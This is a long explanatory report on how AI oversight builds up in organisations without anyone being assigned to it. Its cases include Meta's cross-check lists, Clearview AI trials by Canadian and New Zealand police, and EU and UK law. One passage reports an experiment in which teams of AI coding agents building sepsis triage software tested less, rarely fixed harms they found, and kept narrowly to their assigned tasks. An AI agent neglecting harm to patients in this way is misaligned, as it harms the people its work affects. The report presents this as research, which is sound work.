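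These figures don't explain why people suggested so few removals. Some may have thought of abolishing a colleague's programme but kept quiet to avoid offending her. Others may have believed the university needed more of everything. To rule out such explanations, the researchers gave people tasks in which nobody could be offended.

In one task, participants had to make a pattern of coloured squares on a grid symmetrical, either by adding squares to the emptier side or by removing them from the fuller side. Only 18 of 91 people, about 20%, favoured removal. People often added squares even when removing them would have been more efficient.

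In another experiment, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single brick at one corner. They would earn money for succeeding but had to pay for each brick they added. The best solution was to remove the corner brick, so that the roof sat directly on the solid part below. According to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, 59% of participants bought extra bricks instead. When researchers reminded participants that removing bricks was free, 61% removed one, compared with 41% of those who weren't reminded. The reminder didn't change what anything cost, so some people must not have thought of removing a brick.

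In the eight experiments in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, people were more likely to miss a good removal when nothing in the task reminded them of it, when they had only one chance to notice that adding wasn't working well, and when something else was taking up their attention. An analyst who answers an AI request during his lunch break is in a rather similar position. Nothing in the recruiter's email prompts him to ask which existing rule he could drop, and he wants to get back to his own work.

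Still, a company rule is quite different from a Lego roof. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, argues that the bias may not always apply, because removing something should sometimes be the easier idea, as it doesn't require imagining anything new. For example, when people imagine how a past event could have gone better, they more often undo something they did than add something they failed to do. By that reasoning, a head of recruitment whose new rule had just caused chaos might immediately think of withdrawing it, and the rules most likely to survive would be those that cause a little trouble every day.

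The researchers suggest that the bias may help explain red tape, but they didn't test this in a bureaucracy. Their results suggest that a reminder helps people who haven't thought of removing something. A reminder would do much less for the recruiter who has thought of it but doesn't want the blame.

### Facebook's cross-check lists

One of the best-documented cases of accretion around an automated system concerns exceptions from rules. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, uses software and human reviewers to find posts that break its rules. At the time of the briefings behind the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022), it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce them. Even if 99% of those decisions had been correct, a million would have been wrong. (Meta created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently.)

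Senior managers at Meta rarely heard about a moderation mistake that affected an ordinary user, but they could hear about one that affected a head of state or a large advertiser. Staff therefore put such users' accounts on lists. Under this programme, which Meta calls cross-check, a listed user's post that seemed to break the rules stayed up until specialised employees had looked at it.

Roberts, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the lists covered 5.8 million users in 2020. In a March 2021 memo, a product manager on the team responsible for preventing mistakes described their growth as exponential. The *Journal* published its investigation that September, based on documents from the former employee Frances Haugen. Facebook replied that much of the material was outdated and that it had identified the problems itself and was working on them.

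No single team had designed the result. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists, human rights defenders or civil society figures to list. It relied on decentralised decisions by staff who knew their local markets. A dedicated team made sure that all eligible government officials were enrolled, and businesses could qualify by spending or earning enough on Meta's services. As a result, the people easiest to justify protecting were among those the programme was most likely to miss.

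Exceptions can also combine. Meta used "technical corrections", which automatically blocked a particular kind of penalty for a particular account. Meta gives the example of reputable publishers that its spam classifier flags by mistake because they post so often. Exempting such a publisher from the spam rules is a reasonable response to a faulty AI system, but another team might exempt the same publisher from a different rule for an equally good reason. Meta acknowledged to the Board that different teams' corrections had together shielded some accounts from a wide range of penalties. It called this inadvertent and blamed a "lack of governance".

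Meta could review a listed user's post up to five times before acting on it, starting with the check that first flagged it and ending, in rare cases, with the company's global leadership. Decisions took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said that most people see a post soon after it is published, so a harmful post could reach nearly its whole audience before Meta removed it.

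The footballer Neymar, for instance, posted intimate images of another person without their consent. According to press reports that the Board cites, the video stayed online for more than a day, and people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the post but left the account open, although it told the Board that it would normally have disabled the account.

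Meta said it had "never intended to operate with a consistent backlog". That may well be true, since accretion produces results that nobody intended. Each added account gave the reviewers a little more work, but whoever added it didn't have to find another reviewer.

In 2021 Meta added a second kind of cross-check, open to everybody's posts. An algorithm chose flagged posts that seemed especially likely to have been flagged by mistake or to reach many people. This was layering, because Meta kept the lists and gave both systems the same reviewers. Posts from listed accounts were guaranteed review, so the reviewers had to deal with them first. If nobody reached one of the other posts within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty. Of the other posts they did review, reviewers found that 70% to 80% were harmless. The new system was evidently good at finding mistakes, but many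 of them probably went uncorrected because reviewers were busy with the lists.

The Board concluded that Meta had built cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. One reason was that Meta chose accounts partly by how senior an executive would have to get involved after a mistake. The Board also found no sign that Meta measured whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It had asked for the list of accounts, but Meta cited privacy law and provided only limited information about each one, so outsiders still can't say exactly who benefited.

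Meta introduced ways to remove accounts only after this criticism began. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021) had asked the Board for advice on whom to include. In a December 2022 update to that post, Meta reported that it had set criteria for adding accounts, reduced the number of employees who could add them, created a removal process and begun annual reviews. Most listings now expired after a year unless renewed, but at the time of the Board's opinion, listings for government and civic figures had no default expiry date.

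Expiry dates can keep a list much shorter. If staff add 1,000 accounts a year and never remove any, the list has 10,000 after ten years. If each account expires after a year and staff renew half of those due, the list levels off at about 2,000, because 1,000 accounts then lapse each year as 1,000 are added. Nobody has to propose removing a particular celebrity, because her account comes off the list unless someone argues for keeping it.

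In March 2023, Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 partly. It was still assessing one and declined five. For example, it declined to label protected accounts publicly because it feared that labels would make them targets. Meta accepted only part of what the Board recommended on removal. Repeated violations would bring an account's audit forward but wouldn't be enough on their own to remove it. Meta was also auditing one small group, former officials and other civic influencers, only every three years, on the grounds that their prominence changed little.

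Meta still faces pressure to add checks. Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that in March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Board how to extend coverage to more users. After the Board's advice, Meta invested further in a different system, in which several reviewers check certain posts before a final decision. This may reduce mistakes for many more people, but it is also one more system to maintain.

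Unlike the insurer's arrangement, Meta's cross-check was an official programme with a large staff. Its lists still kept growing because nobody with authority over all of them limited what each team could add.

### Rules about AI in other organisations

There is much less evidence on how rules for staff's own use of AI build up. For *Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap*, Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people at different levels of a public organisation in Kenya. Employees had begun using generative AI on their own initiative, and shadow AI became widespread while formal controls lagged behind. Managers responded bit by bit, giving informal guidance and strengthening human oversight of the work. People remained accountable for their work whether or not they had used AI.

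This resembles the first half of accretion, in which practice changes first and managers adjust to it in small steps. Jonathan and colleagues regard this as evidence that responsible use of AI is a process of adaptation rather than one-off compliance. Their reading is fair, but interviews in a single organisation can't establish how common the pattern is. A stronger test of accretion would be to follow the same managers for several years and record which guidance they withdrew.

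In the spring of 2023, employees of Samsung's semiconductor business pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, soon after the company had allowed them to use it. Bloomberg News reported that Samsung then sent staff a memo banning generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. The ban covered far more than the tool and behaviour that had caused the trouble, which is understandable when a company doesn't yet know what else might go wrong. Samsung told staff that the restriction was temporary, until it had prepared a secure way to use such tools.

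Samsung's management had the authority to make this rule, so it wasn't informal oversight, but the case shows how quickly an incident can lead to a broad rule. It also illustrates a general weakness of temporary measures. A rule that applies "until we have a secure alternative" doesn't expire automatically, as a rule with an end date would, because somebody has to check whether the organisation has such an alternative.

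### Whether more layers mean less control

Four uncoordinated rules about transcription could still protect candidates better than none. But Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that adding governance can also do harm. He says that as regulation and AI both become more complex, organisations create more visible governance, such as committees, policies and audits, and can lose actual control of their AI systems as a result.

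He proposes four mechanisms. First, each new function takes a share of the decision, so authority fragments. In a bank that uses AI for lending, technology staff run the system, lawyers manage liability, compliance staff interpret the regulations, another team looks after the data, and operational managers act on the results. Second, some of the new structures are symbolic, such as a committee that can advise but not veto. Third, control moves to suppliers when the organisation relies on their models and compliance tools. Fourth, people who fear liability, or don't know whose decision it is, hesitate when something needs stopping.

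Frimpong distinguishes inversion from decoupling, an older idea in sociology in which an organisation adopts impressive formal structures that have little connection to its daily work. A decoupled committee is useless but harmless, whereas a committee under inversion makes matters worse because it takes authority away from somebody who could have acted.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom, the best-known defender of small steps, compared two ways of making policy in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). In the first, officials list all their goals, examine every option and choose the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complicated problems, because nobody has enough information and people don't agree enough about the goals. He argued that officials actually use the second way, in which they compare a few options that differ slightly from the present policy,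 try one, and then adjust it.

Lindblom considered this a good method as well as a common one. Officials can better predict the effects of small changes because these resemble changes they have already made. If a step goes wrong, they can reverse it before it does serious damage. People can also agree on a step without agreeing on why they want it. The insurer's lawyer may care about lawsuits and the head of recruitment about the company's reputation, but both can support telling candidates about the recording. Lindblom also expected that if one department overlooked an important interest, another department or group would speak up for it.

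He also admitted that officials who look only at small departures from current policy may overlook an excellent option because no earlier step led towards it. At the insurer, scrapping all four transcription rules and choosing a better tool might be such an option.

Yehezkel Dror replied in "Muddling Through: 'Science' or Inertia?" (1964) that small steps work only when existing policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the available means of dealing with them stay much the same. AI at work doesn't meet those conditions very well. Many organisations have no satisfactory policy to adjust, and a tool can change in ways that make last year's experience a poor guide.

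Accretion also lacks much of what attracted Lindblom to muddling through. His officials learn from each step before taking the next. At the insurer, nobody compared the number of misdirected summaries before and after the second check, so nobody learned that it had become unnecessary. The job candidates also have no department to speak up for them. A defender of small steps could reasonably answer that this is a reason to improve feedback, and that a grand plan drawn up in the first week would have lacked it too.

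Neither Frimpong nor Lindblom tests his argument. Frimpong describes his hypothesis as conceptual and supports it with older research on organisations and with findings that many AI governance roles are advisory and short of resources. But even if advisory committees are common in organisations with poor control, they may not have caused it, because organisations with the most complicated AI probably have both more committees and more difficulty controlling their systems. Lindblom argued from a general account of how administrators work, illustrated with examples, and didn't measure whether small steps produced better results.

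Cross-check offers some evidence on whether extra layers weaken control, although business concerns drove it more than regulation did. Under the list system, any reviewer could end the process by clearing a post, so it came down only if every reviewer found a violation. Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time and they judge independently. If a post breaks the rules, the chance that two further reviewers both say so is 81%. With four further reviewers, it falls to about 66%. Each extra layer delays the decision and makes a harmful post more likely to stay up.

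The same layers have the opposite effect on a harmless post that Meta has flagged by mistake. Meta would remove it only if every reviewer were wrong, and the chance of that is 1% with two reviewers and 0.01% with four. (Real reviewers probably share some blind spots, so both effects would be weaker in practice.) The extra reviews gave Meta more control over wrongful removals but less over missed violations. Meta told the Board that it preferred to leave some violations up, so by its own standard the layers did part of what it wanted. Anyone testing the inversion hypothesis would have to specify what the organisation is trying to control.

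The Board also recommended that at least two employees on different teams approve each addition to the lists. Meta didn't adopt this, arguing that a second approver would take staff away from urgent cases and that its teams sometimes had to add an account quickly. Frimpong raises much the same worry about slow intervention. Meta chose regular audits instead, which leave the decision with one person and check it later.

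Meta's reforms as a whole also count somewhat against a strong version of the hypothesis. The company wrote more formal rules, several of which, such as expiry dates and limits on who could add accounts, made it harder for the lists to grow as they had before. Frimpong allows for this, since he expects inversion mainly where governance expands but nobody gains the authority to act on it.

A researcher could test the idea more directly by recording how long organisations take to switch off a faulty AI system before and after they add a committee or approval step. If inversion is occurring, the time should rise most where the new committee or approver cannot itself order the shutdown.

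## What is missing when nobody was assigned

Suppose the insurer learns that its transcription tool garbles strong accents, and that some candidates may have missed out on a job as a result. Somebody should stop recruiters from using the tool, find out which other departments have it, and reconsider those candidates. The analyst can suggest these steps by email, but someone with a full mandate could order them, and the company could ask her why if she didn't.

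The two kinds of oversight can differ on seven points:

| | Nobody has the job | Somebody has a full mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a use | The reviewer can object, or ask a manager to step in | The reviewer can order staff to stop |
| Duty to look for unreported uses | None; the reviewer answers the questions that arrive | The reviewer has to search, for example in expense claims |
| Coverage | Depends on who has heard of the reviewer | A stated set of tools and departments |
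| Records | Old emails and memory | A register that colleagues can read |
| Consistency | Depends on whether the reviewer recalls earlier answers | Written criteria, with reasons for any exception |
| Appeal | Staff can ask somebody else or ignore the answer | A named person can overturn the decision |
| Continuity | Questions go unanswered when the reviewer leaves | A successor takes over the role and its records |

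The right-hand column describes a good mandate. Many real mandates fall short of it, such as those of the review boards that can only advise. Informal oversight also needn't be worse on every point. One analyst with a good memory may well decide more consistently than a committee whose members change every year.

He is at a clear disadvantage in finding the AI tools his colleagues use. He could answer every question within the hour and still know about only a fraction of them, and he couldn't tell from his inbox how large that fraction is.

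The lack of an appeal can hurt careful employees most. Suppose a candidate with epilepsy asks for a change to the interview, and the recruiter needs to record the request, but the analyst's condition about health information forbids it. A careless recruiter would record it anyway, while a careful one could ask only the analyst for an exception, and he may not feel entitled to grant one.

### What accountability requires

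Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a manager, a court, a regulator or anyone else able to question and judge the actor.

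The insurer's analyst could probably explain his decision, since he read the supplier's terms, but he has no forum to explain it to. Nobody has the job of asking him about AI tools or judging his answers, and his manager could hardly mark him down for poor work on a task she never gave him.

The analyst might still get the blame if the tool leaked interviews. But a company that punishes him after an accident, without having questioned any of his earlier decisions, has met only the last part of Bovens's definition of accountability. He would have had no chance to correct a mistake before it caused harm.

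Two police forces tried the same AI product at about the same time, and official reports describe what each could and couldn't explain afterwards. The product came from Clearview AI, an American company that had collected more than three billion images from websites without asking the people in them. A customer uploads a photo of a face, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from.

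### Clearview AI at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, began using Clearview in October 2019. The fullest account of its use is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the Way Forward* (2021). The force bought two licences for its National Child Exploitation Crime Centre, which works to identify victims of online sexual abuse. Officers also opened 17 free trial accounts, bringing the total to 19. The accounts belonged to staff at national headquarters and in four provinces.

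No central office approved new ways of collecting personal information. Officers could try them if somebody at the local level agreed, and supervisors decided whether to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a study of the risks a project poses to people's privacy.

Canadian government policy required a privacy impact assessment for new or substantially changed programmes that handle personal information. It also required the RCMP to tell the Privacy Commissioner about plans that could affect Canadians' privacy. But the RCMP mentioned these assessments only in its information technology manuals and had no training material on how to do one. It did not carry out an assessment for any of the 19 accounts before officers started searching. The RCMP did not report that anyone with a trial account had broken an internal rule, which suggests that its own rules required little.

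In January 2020, the Commissioner's office asked whether the RCMP used Clearview. The force's privacy staff asked its technical experts, none of whom knew about the accounts, so the RCMP replied that it did not. It corrected the answer in February, after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP.

The force then struggled to say what it had used the software for. In May it reported 78 uses, of which 19 were to identify victims, 14 to find suspects who were evading the police, and 45 to test the software. Some of these figures relied on officers' memories, because nobody had to keep track of searches outside an investigation. Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP explained that one "use" could involve several searches, for instance with photographs of the same child at different ages. That is plausible, but the force couldn't match the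 searches to the uses, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that about 85% of the searches remained unaccounted for. This doesn't show that officers misused the software, but it means nobody can rule out misuse.

Unlike the insurer's analyst, the RCMP had a forum, the Commissioner's office, which could question the force and judge its conduct but could only recommend changes. The force could not meet the first part of Bovens's definition, which requires an explanation, because it had no records to base one on.

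The office found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, reasoning that a public body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Act did not expressly require it to confirm a supplier's legal authority and that it lacked the expertise to do so, but it accepted the office's recommendations.

By then the RCMP had tightened its rules. A March 2020 order limited face search to identifying victims in child sexual exploitation cases and to imminent threats of death or serious injury. A senior officer had to approve each request, and every use had to be reported to headquarters. The RCMP also put the Clearview accounts under central management and began to audit searches. When Clearview left Canada that July, the force had completed only a checklist for deciding whether it needed a privacy assessment. In March 2021 it launched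 the National Technology Onboarding Program, a unit meant to identify, assess and track new investigative techniques.

### Clearview AI at New Zealand Police

New Zealand's police contacted Clearview in January 2020 and ran a free trial in February and March. RNZ (2020), the country's public broadcaster, revealed the trial that May and reported that the high-tech crime unit appeared not to have sought the necessary clearance. New Zealand Police's own investigation, *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020), found that the team had consulted the police's lawyers and privacy staff and had briefed an operational governance group, which supported the test.

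The lawyers and privacy staff advised that the police would need a privacy impact assessment and a formal legal review to use the software after the trial, but the trial could go ahead without either. The free trial did not get a full review, much as a purchase below a cost threshold would not. But this distinction did not protect the people in the photographs, because the police had already sent their faces to Clearview.

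Three users ran 133 searches with photographs of police volunteers and other available images, and 49 with data from real cases, but the review describes the test as "non-operational". It also records that users noted no positive results, although according to New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, a police manager had earlier spoken of one successful match. Even a small trial that a group had approved left some uncertainty about what had happened.

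Several people never got the chance to object to the trial. The IPCA, the independent body that handles complaints about the police, reports in its summary *Use of emergent technologies* (2020) that the force's top leadership had not approved the trial. Nor had anyone consulted the Privacy Commissioner or the Government Chief Data Steward, who advises public bodies on their use of data. The Commissioner told researchers at the University of Auckland that consulting his office would have been good practice but that no formal rule required it, according to *On facial recognition, police, and regulation of new technologies*, from Koi Tū: The Centre for Informed Futures.

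The head of the police then asked for a stocktake of other new technology, which found close to 20 tools that the force had tested or put into use. Many had gone through proper approval, but some had not. One investigator had written a program to copy material from dark web sites, and nobody had formally approved it. Another tool searches file-sharing networks for people offering images of child abuse. Staff had trained on it as early as 2011, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether anyone had approved its first use.

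These findings show the value of giving someone the job of looking. Some of the tools had been there for years before anyone was assigned to list them.

The New Zealand Police review called the force's use of new technology "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through". A privacy adviser in the police's Assurance Group wrote it. That group's privacy staff had advised on the Clearview trial, so the review partly assessed their own work. The IPCA, which oversaw the review, agreed with its outcome.

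The police set up a central governance group that reports to a member of the top leadership, and in September 2020 they published a policy on trials of new technology. They also commissioned two academics, Nessa Lynch and Andrew Chen, to examine facial recognition. Victoria University of Wellington's *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology* (2021) reports that the pair made ten recommendations. Chen later joined the force as chief adviser in its technology assurance team, which, according to Biometric Update, the police had formed after the Clearview trial.

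By July 2024, New Zealand Police policy required approval before any trial of a new technology and before any new use of an existing one. Many approval processes lack the second requirement. Under it, a reviewer who had approved a camera system for counting people would have to consider it again if somebody wanted to use it to recognise visitors' faces.

New Zealand's police could name the group that had supported their trial and give a fairly precise count of searches, while the RCMP could do neither for most of its accounts. But in both countries the Privacy Commissioner learned about Clearview only after officers had used it, so neither commissioner could question the decision beforehand, however good the police records were.

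### Why people leave a problem to somebody else

Many people at the RCMP could have asked whether Clearview was lawful. One explanation for why they didn't is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others could act too.

In a classic experiment, published in 1968 as "Bystander Intervention in Emergencies", the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students sit in separate rooms and talk over an intercom. The students then heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

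More witnesses also means more people who might help, so the victim's chances depend on both effects. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, and they decide independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. With two people who each have a 62% chance, it is 86%. On these figures, the victim would be about as likely to get help with one witness as with five. By the same reasoning, a manager who emails one colleague about a doubtful AI tool and copies in four more may get the tool no more scrutiny than if she had written only to the first.

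For "Would I Be Helped?" (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Help was more likely when more people were present. But those bystanders could see the danger and one another. A security analyst can't see whether a lawyer two floors up has already looked at a tool, so the experiment with separate rooms is probably the closer comparison.

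It's also unclear how much of the RCMP's failure was due to diffusion of responsibility. The force had no training material on privacy assessments, and officers who don't know that these assessments exist won't start one, even if nobody else can. Ignorance may therefore explain as much of the failure as the presence of others does.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether naming one responsible party helps, using AI agents rather than employees. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

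It was impossible to meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the software would have to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

One study compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders, with every agent in a team running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to try to fix a harm when they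 found one. Many kept to the part they had been given.

The researchers then tried several ways of assigning responsibility:

- **Everyone:** they told each coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This didn't close the gap.
- **Reporting upwards:** coders had to take any safety concern to the project manager. This didn't close it either, perhaps because a duty to report a problem is of little use if nobody looks for one.
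- **A safety lead:** the project manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to change anybody's code. Across the models, teams with a lead caught about 26 points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams, although the results were uneven for two of the five models.
- **A lead and a document:** the project manager also wrote down what the system had to do to be safe and gave this to every coder. The combination worked most reliably.

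Better checking seems to account for most of the lead's effect. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that matched on whether an agent had tested the software, found a harm and tried to fix it, the lead's advantage over an ordinary team shrank from 26 points to 6. However, another AI model classified the behaviour from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, so it may have been more likely to label behaviour as neglect in runs that ended badly. It did have to support every judgement with a quotation.

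The evidence from a second task, a system for recommending news articles, was weaker. Teams again did worse than single agents, but the agents' checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models were from Anthropic's Claude family.

This may not apply to a company's staff, who have pay rises to think about and often a main job besides oversight, while an AI safety lead has neither. But the experiment's design is still useful, because the successful lead was given not only a title but also a scope (the whole system), a duty to make it safe, and the authority and tools to change other agents' work. The coders who shared responsibility with everyone else had also been told to fix problems anywhere, so having a single owner probably mattered too.

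### Whether naming somebody is enough

Organisations that do name somebody often provide less than that. Frimpong, who proposed the governance inversion hypothesis, also surveyed senior staff at 351 organisations for *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026). One question asked how much authority the top AI governance role had:

| Authority of the top AI governance role | Organisations | Share of the 285 that answered | Share of all 351 |
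|---|---|---|---|
| Can approve or veto AI systems | 58 | 20% | 17% |
| Advises, with some influence | 113 | 40% | 32% |
| Handles only documentation or compliance | 56 | 20% | 16% |
| Symbolic | 39 | 14% | 11% |
| Not sure | 19 | 7% | 5% |

The paper gives the percentages in the last column, which make every answer look rarer because they include 66 organisations without a valid answer. Other figures in the paper imply that only about 214 of the organisations had any formal AI governance role, so at least 71 of the 285 in the middle column were rating a role that didn't formally exist. Some of those may have chosen "symbolic" for that reason. If all 58 organisations with a veto were among the 214, the share with real power would still be a minority, at 27%.

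Frimpong looked for organisations that used AI or showed an interest in governing it, including some that were advertising governance jobs, and asked respondents to pass the questionnaire on. This non-random sample probably makes formal roles look more common than they are. Only one senior person answered for each organisation, and that person may overestimate or underestimate a colleague's influence.

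When asked whom the top role reports to, 79 of the 282 respondents who answered were not sure, more than chose any other answer. If senior staff don't know who supervises the person in charge of AI, it is doubtful that anybody regularly asks that person for the explanation that Bovens's definition calls for.

The RCMP's later history shows how slowly a new office can become established. Its internal *Audit of Emerging Investigative Technologies* (2023) examined the force between November 2021 and October 2022, after it had created the onboarding programme. The auditors excluded facial recognition because of legal proceedings, but found much the same gaps elsewhere. New investigative technology had no single owner. The programme lacked full funding and an established procedure, and nobody had to involve it in assessing a new tool. In May 2022, the head of the force told commanding officers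 that anyone considering new operational technology needed to consult the programme.

The auditors' best example is genetic genealogy, in which a laboratory compares DNA from a crime scene or unidentified remains with commercial family history databases. Investigators usually paid by card because the first bill was below $10,000, the threshold above which they needed a written contract. According to the auditors, they used the technique rarely and chose cases very carefully. But, as with Clearview, the force could not say how often they had used it, who had used it or why.

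The RCMP has since made it policy for staff to consult the programme before they test, buy, develop or deploy any operational technology. This gives the programme a clear scope but does not ensure that its reviews are good, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of the RCMP’s collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024) found when it looked at a service called Babel X.

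Babel X lets police search social media and a range of databases from other companies, some of which collect material from the dark web or the locations of mobile phones. The RCMP assessed dozens of these sources. It described each in less than half a page, completed a yes-or-no checklist about its privacy policy, and recorded no risks. Yet one supplier warned in its licence agreement that search results might include information that was illegal for the customer to possess. In its papers, the RCMP described another source as "infiltrating and maintaining access to closed sources". The onboarding programme provisionally approved Babel X in April 2023.

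The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had confirmed a month earlier that the RCMP had set up the structures and training it promised after Clearview. The Office now found that the programme's review had missed obvious warning signs, and it recommended that the force stop using the sources that require a login until it had checked each one properly. The RCMP refused, replying that its contract required Babel Street, the company behind the service, to obey Canadian privacy law, and that it had no authority to investigate the company's confidential contracts with its suppliers. Another government department had advised that suitable contract terms were enough.

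The Commissioner's office made the stronger argument about the warning signs, since no one needs special authority to read a supplier's public terms. But the two sides also disagreed about how much a buyer must find out, and creating an oversight office could not settle that. A mandate names the person who has to check but may not say what counts as a proper check.

The same investigation mentions a unit that was already responsible for overseeing the RCMP's use of online information. In 2020, the force's auditors found that the unit lacked the capacity, resources and authority for this, and that most officers did not know the policies it was supposed to enforce. The unit had a duty and a scope but lacked the other two parts of a mandate.

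In *Who should own AI?*, Smith (2026) argues that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance reviews and managers' authority. The police cases fit that argument, but Smith's evidence is indirect. It comes from a survey of 2,891 European leaders about inclusive workplace culture, which Smith applies to AI by analogy.

None of this evidence shows that organisations have fewer harms from AI after they assign somebody to oversee it. Frimpong's survey asked about roles, not results, and he states that it can't connect the two. The police reports follow two forces without comparing them with similar forces that changed nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues measured outcomes, but for software agents.

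A fair test in human organisations would be difficult, partly because a good reviewer finds problems that nobody had noticed. If the insurer appointed a reviewer and she went through a year of expense claims, the number of known AI incidents would probably rise. A researcher who only counted incidents before and after might conclude that she had made things worse. To avoid this, the researcher would have to look for harms in the same way in both periods, for example by checking a random sample of interview transcripts against the recordings.

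## What the law makes of oversight nobody assigned

The insurer's analyst has no mandate, but his lunchtime email can still have legal consequences, depending on where the company is, who is harmed and what kind of harm it is. Few laws, if any, require an ordinary company to put one person in charge of all its AI. Some laws require a named person for particular AI systems or industries. Older American doctrines can also impose duties on people who start doing a job nobody gave them.

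### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them in their work, which it calls deployers. Most of the deployers' duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

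The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the main provision on deployers. Its second paragraph requires deployers to assign human oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They would find that duty hard to meet if the overseer had no way to get the system switched off.

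For a single system, this comes close to a full mandate. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and doesn't require a chief AI officer or a committee. A company with ten high-risk systems could appoint ten overseers and still have nobody looking for unreported tools. The IAPP warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies the requirement.

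Somebody also has to decide whether a system is high-risk. A tool that ranks the insurer's job applicants would almost certainly qualify. One that only transcribes interviews might not, because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that also writes summaries is harder to classify. According to the IAPP, most teams have opinions on such questions, but few have an approved written decision.

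The duty to assign oversight hasn't started yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These dates now apply:

| High-risk system | Start of the duty to assign human oversight |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
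| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the third row, the insurer's current tool could stay outside the Act for years, even if it counts as high-risk. If the supplier redesigned it in 2028, the duty would begin, and the insurer would need somebody to notice the redesign.

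Once the duty applies, a deployer that breaches it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act already places a duty on deployers concerning their staff's AI literacy, but the 2026 changes weakened that duty too. Deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Senior managers in UK finance

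The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but in finance it goes further than the EU in assigning responsibility to individuals. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), lawmakers wrote detailed requirements into statute because confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis.

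The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *SYSC 26 Senior managers and certification regime* requires one or more senior managers to have overall responsibility at all times for each of a firm's activities, business areas and management functions. It covers banks, larger insurers and certain other firms with the most extensive obligations. Any responsibility a firm fails to allocate falls to the chief executive by default, but the FCA wants firms to allocate responsibilities "expressly and with thought" and to record the result.

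If the insurer were a large British company, a senior manager would therefore already be responsible for recruitment, including the transcription tool, even if she had never heard of it. She needn't control it from day to day. In one of the FCA's examples, a head of sales reports to an executive director, who reports to the board, and only the director has overall responsibility for sales. The analyst is probably several levels further down and wouldn't have overall responsibility either.

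The regime has no dedicated role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention to fall first on the executive in charge of operations, who usually looks after technology, and on the chief risk officer. But it doubts that a manager in charge of insurance claims could escape responsibility by pointing to those two colleagues.

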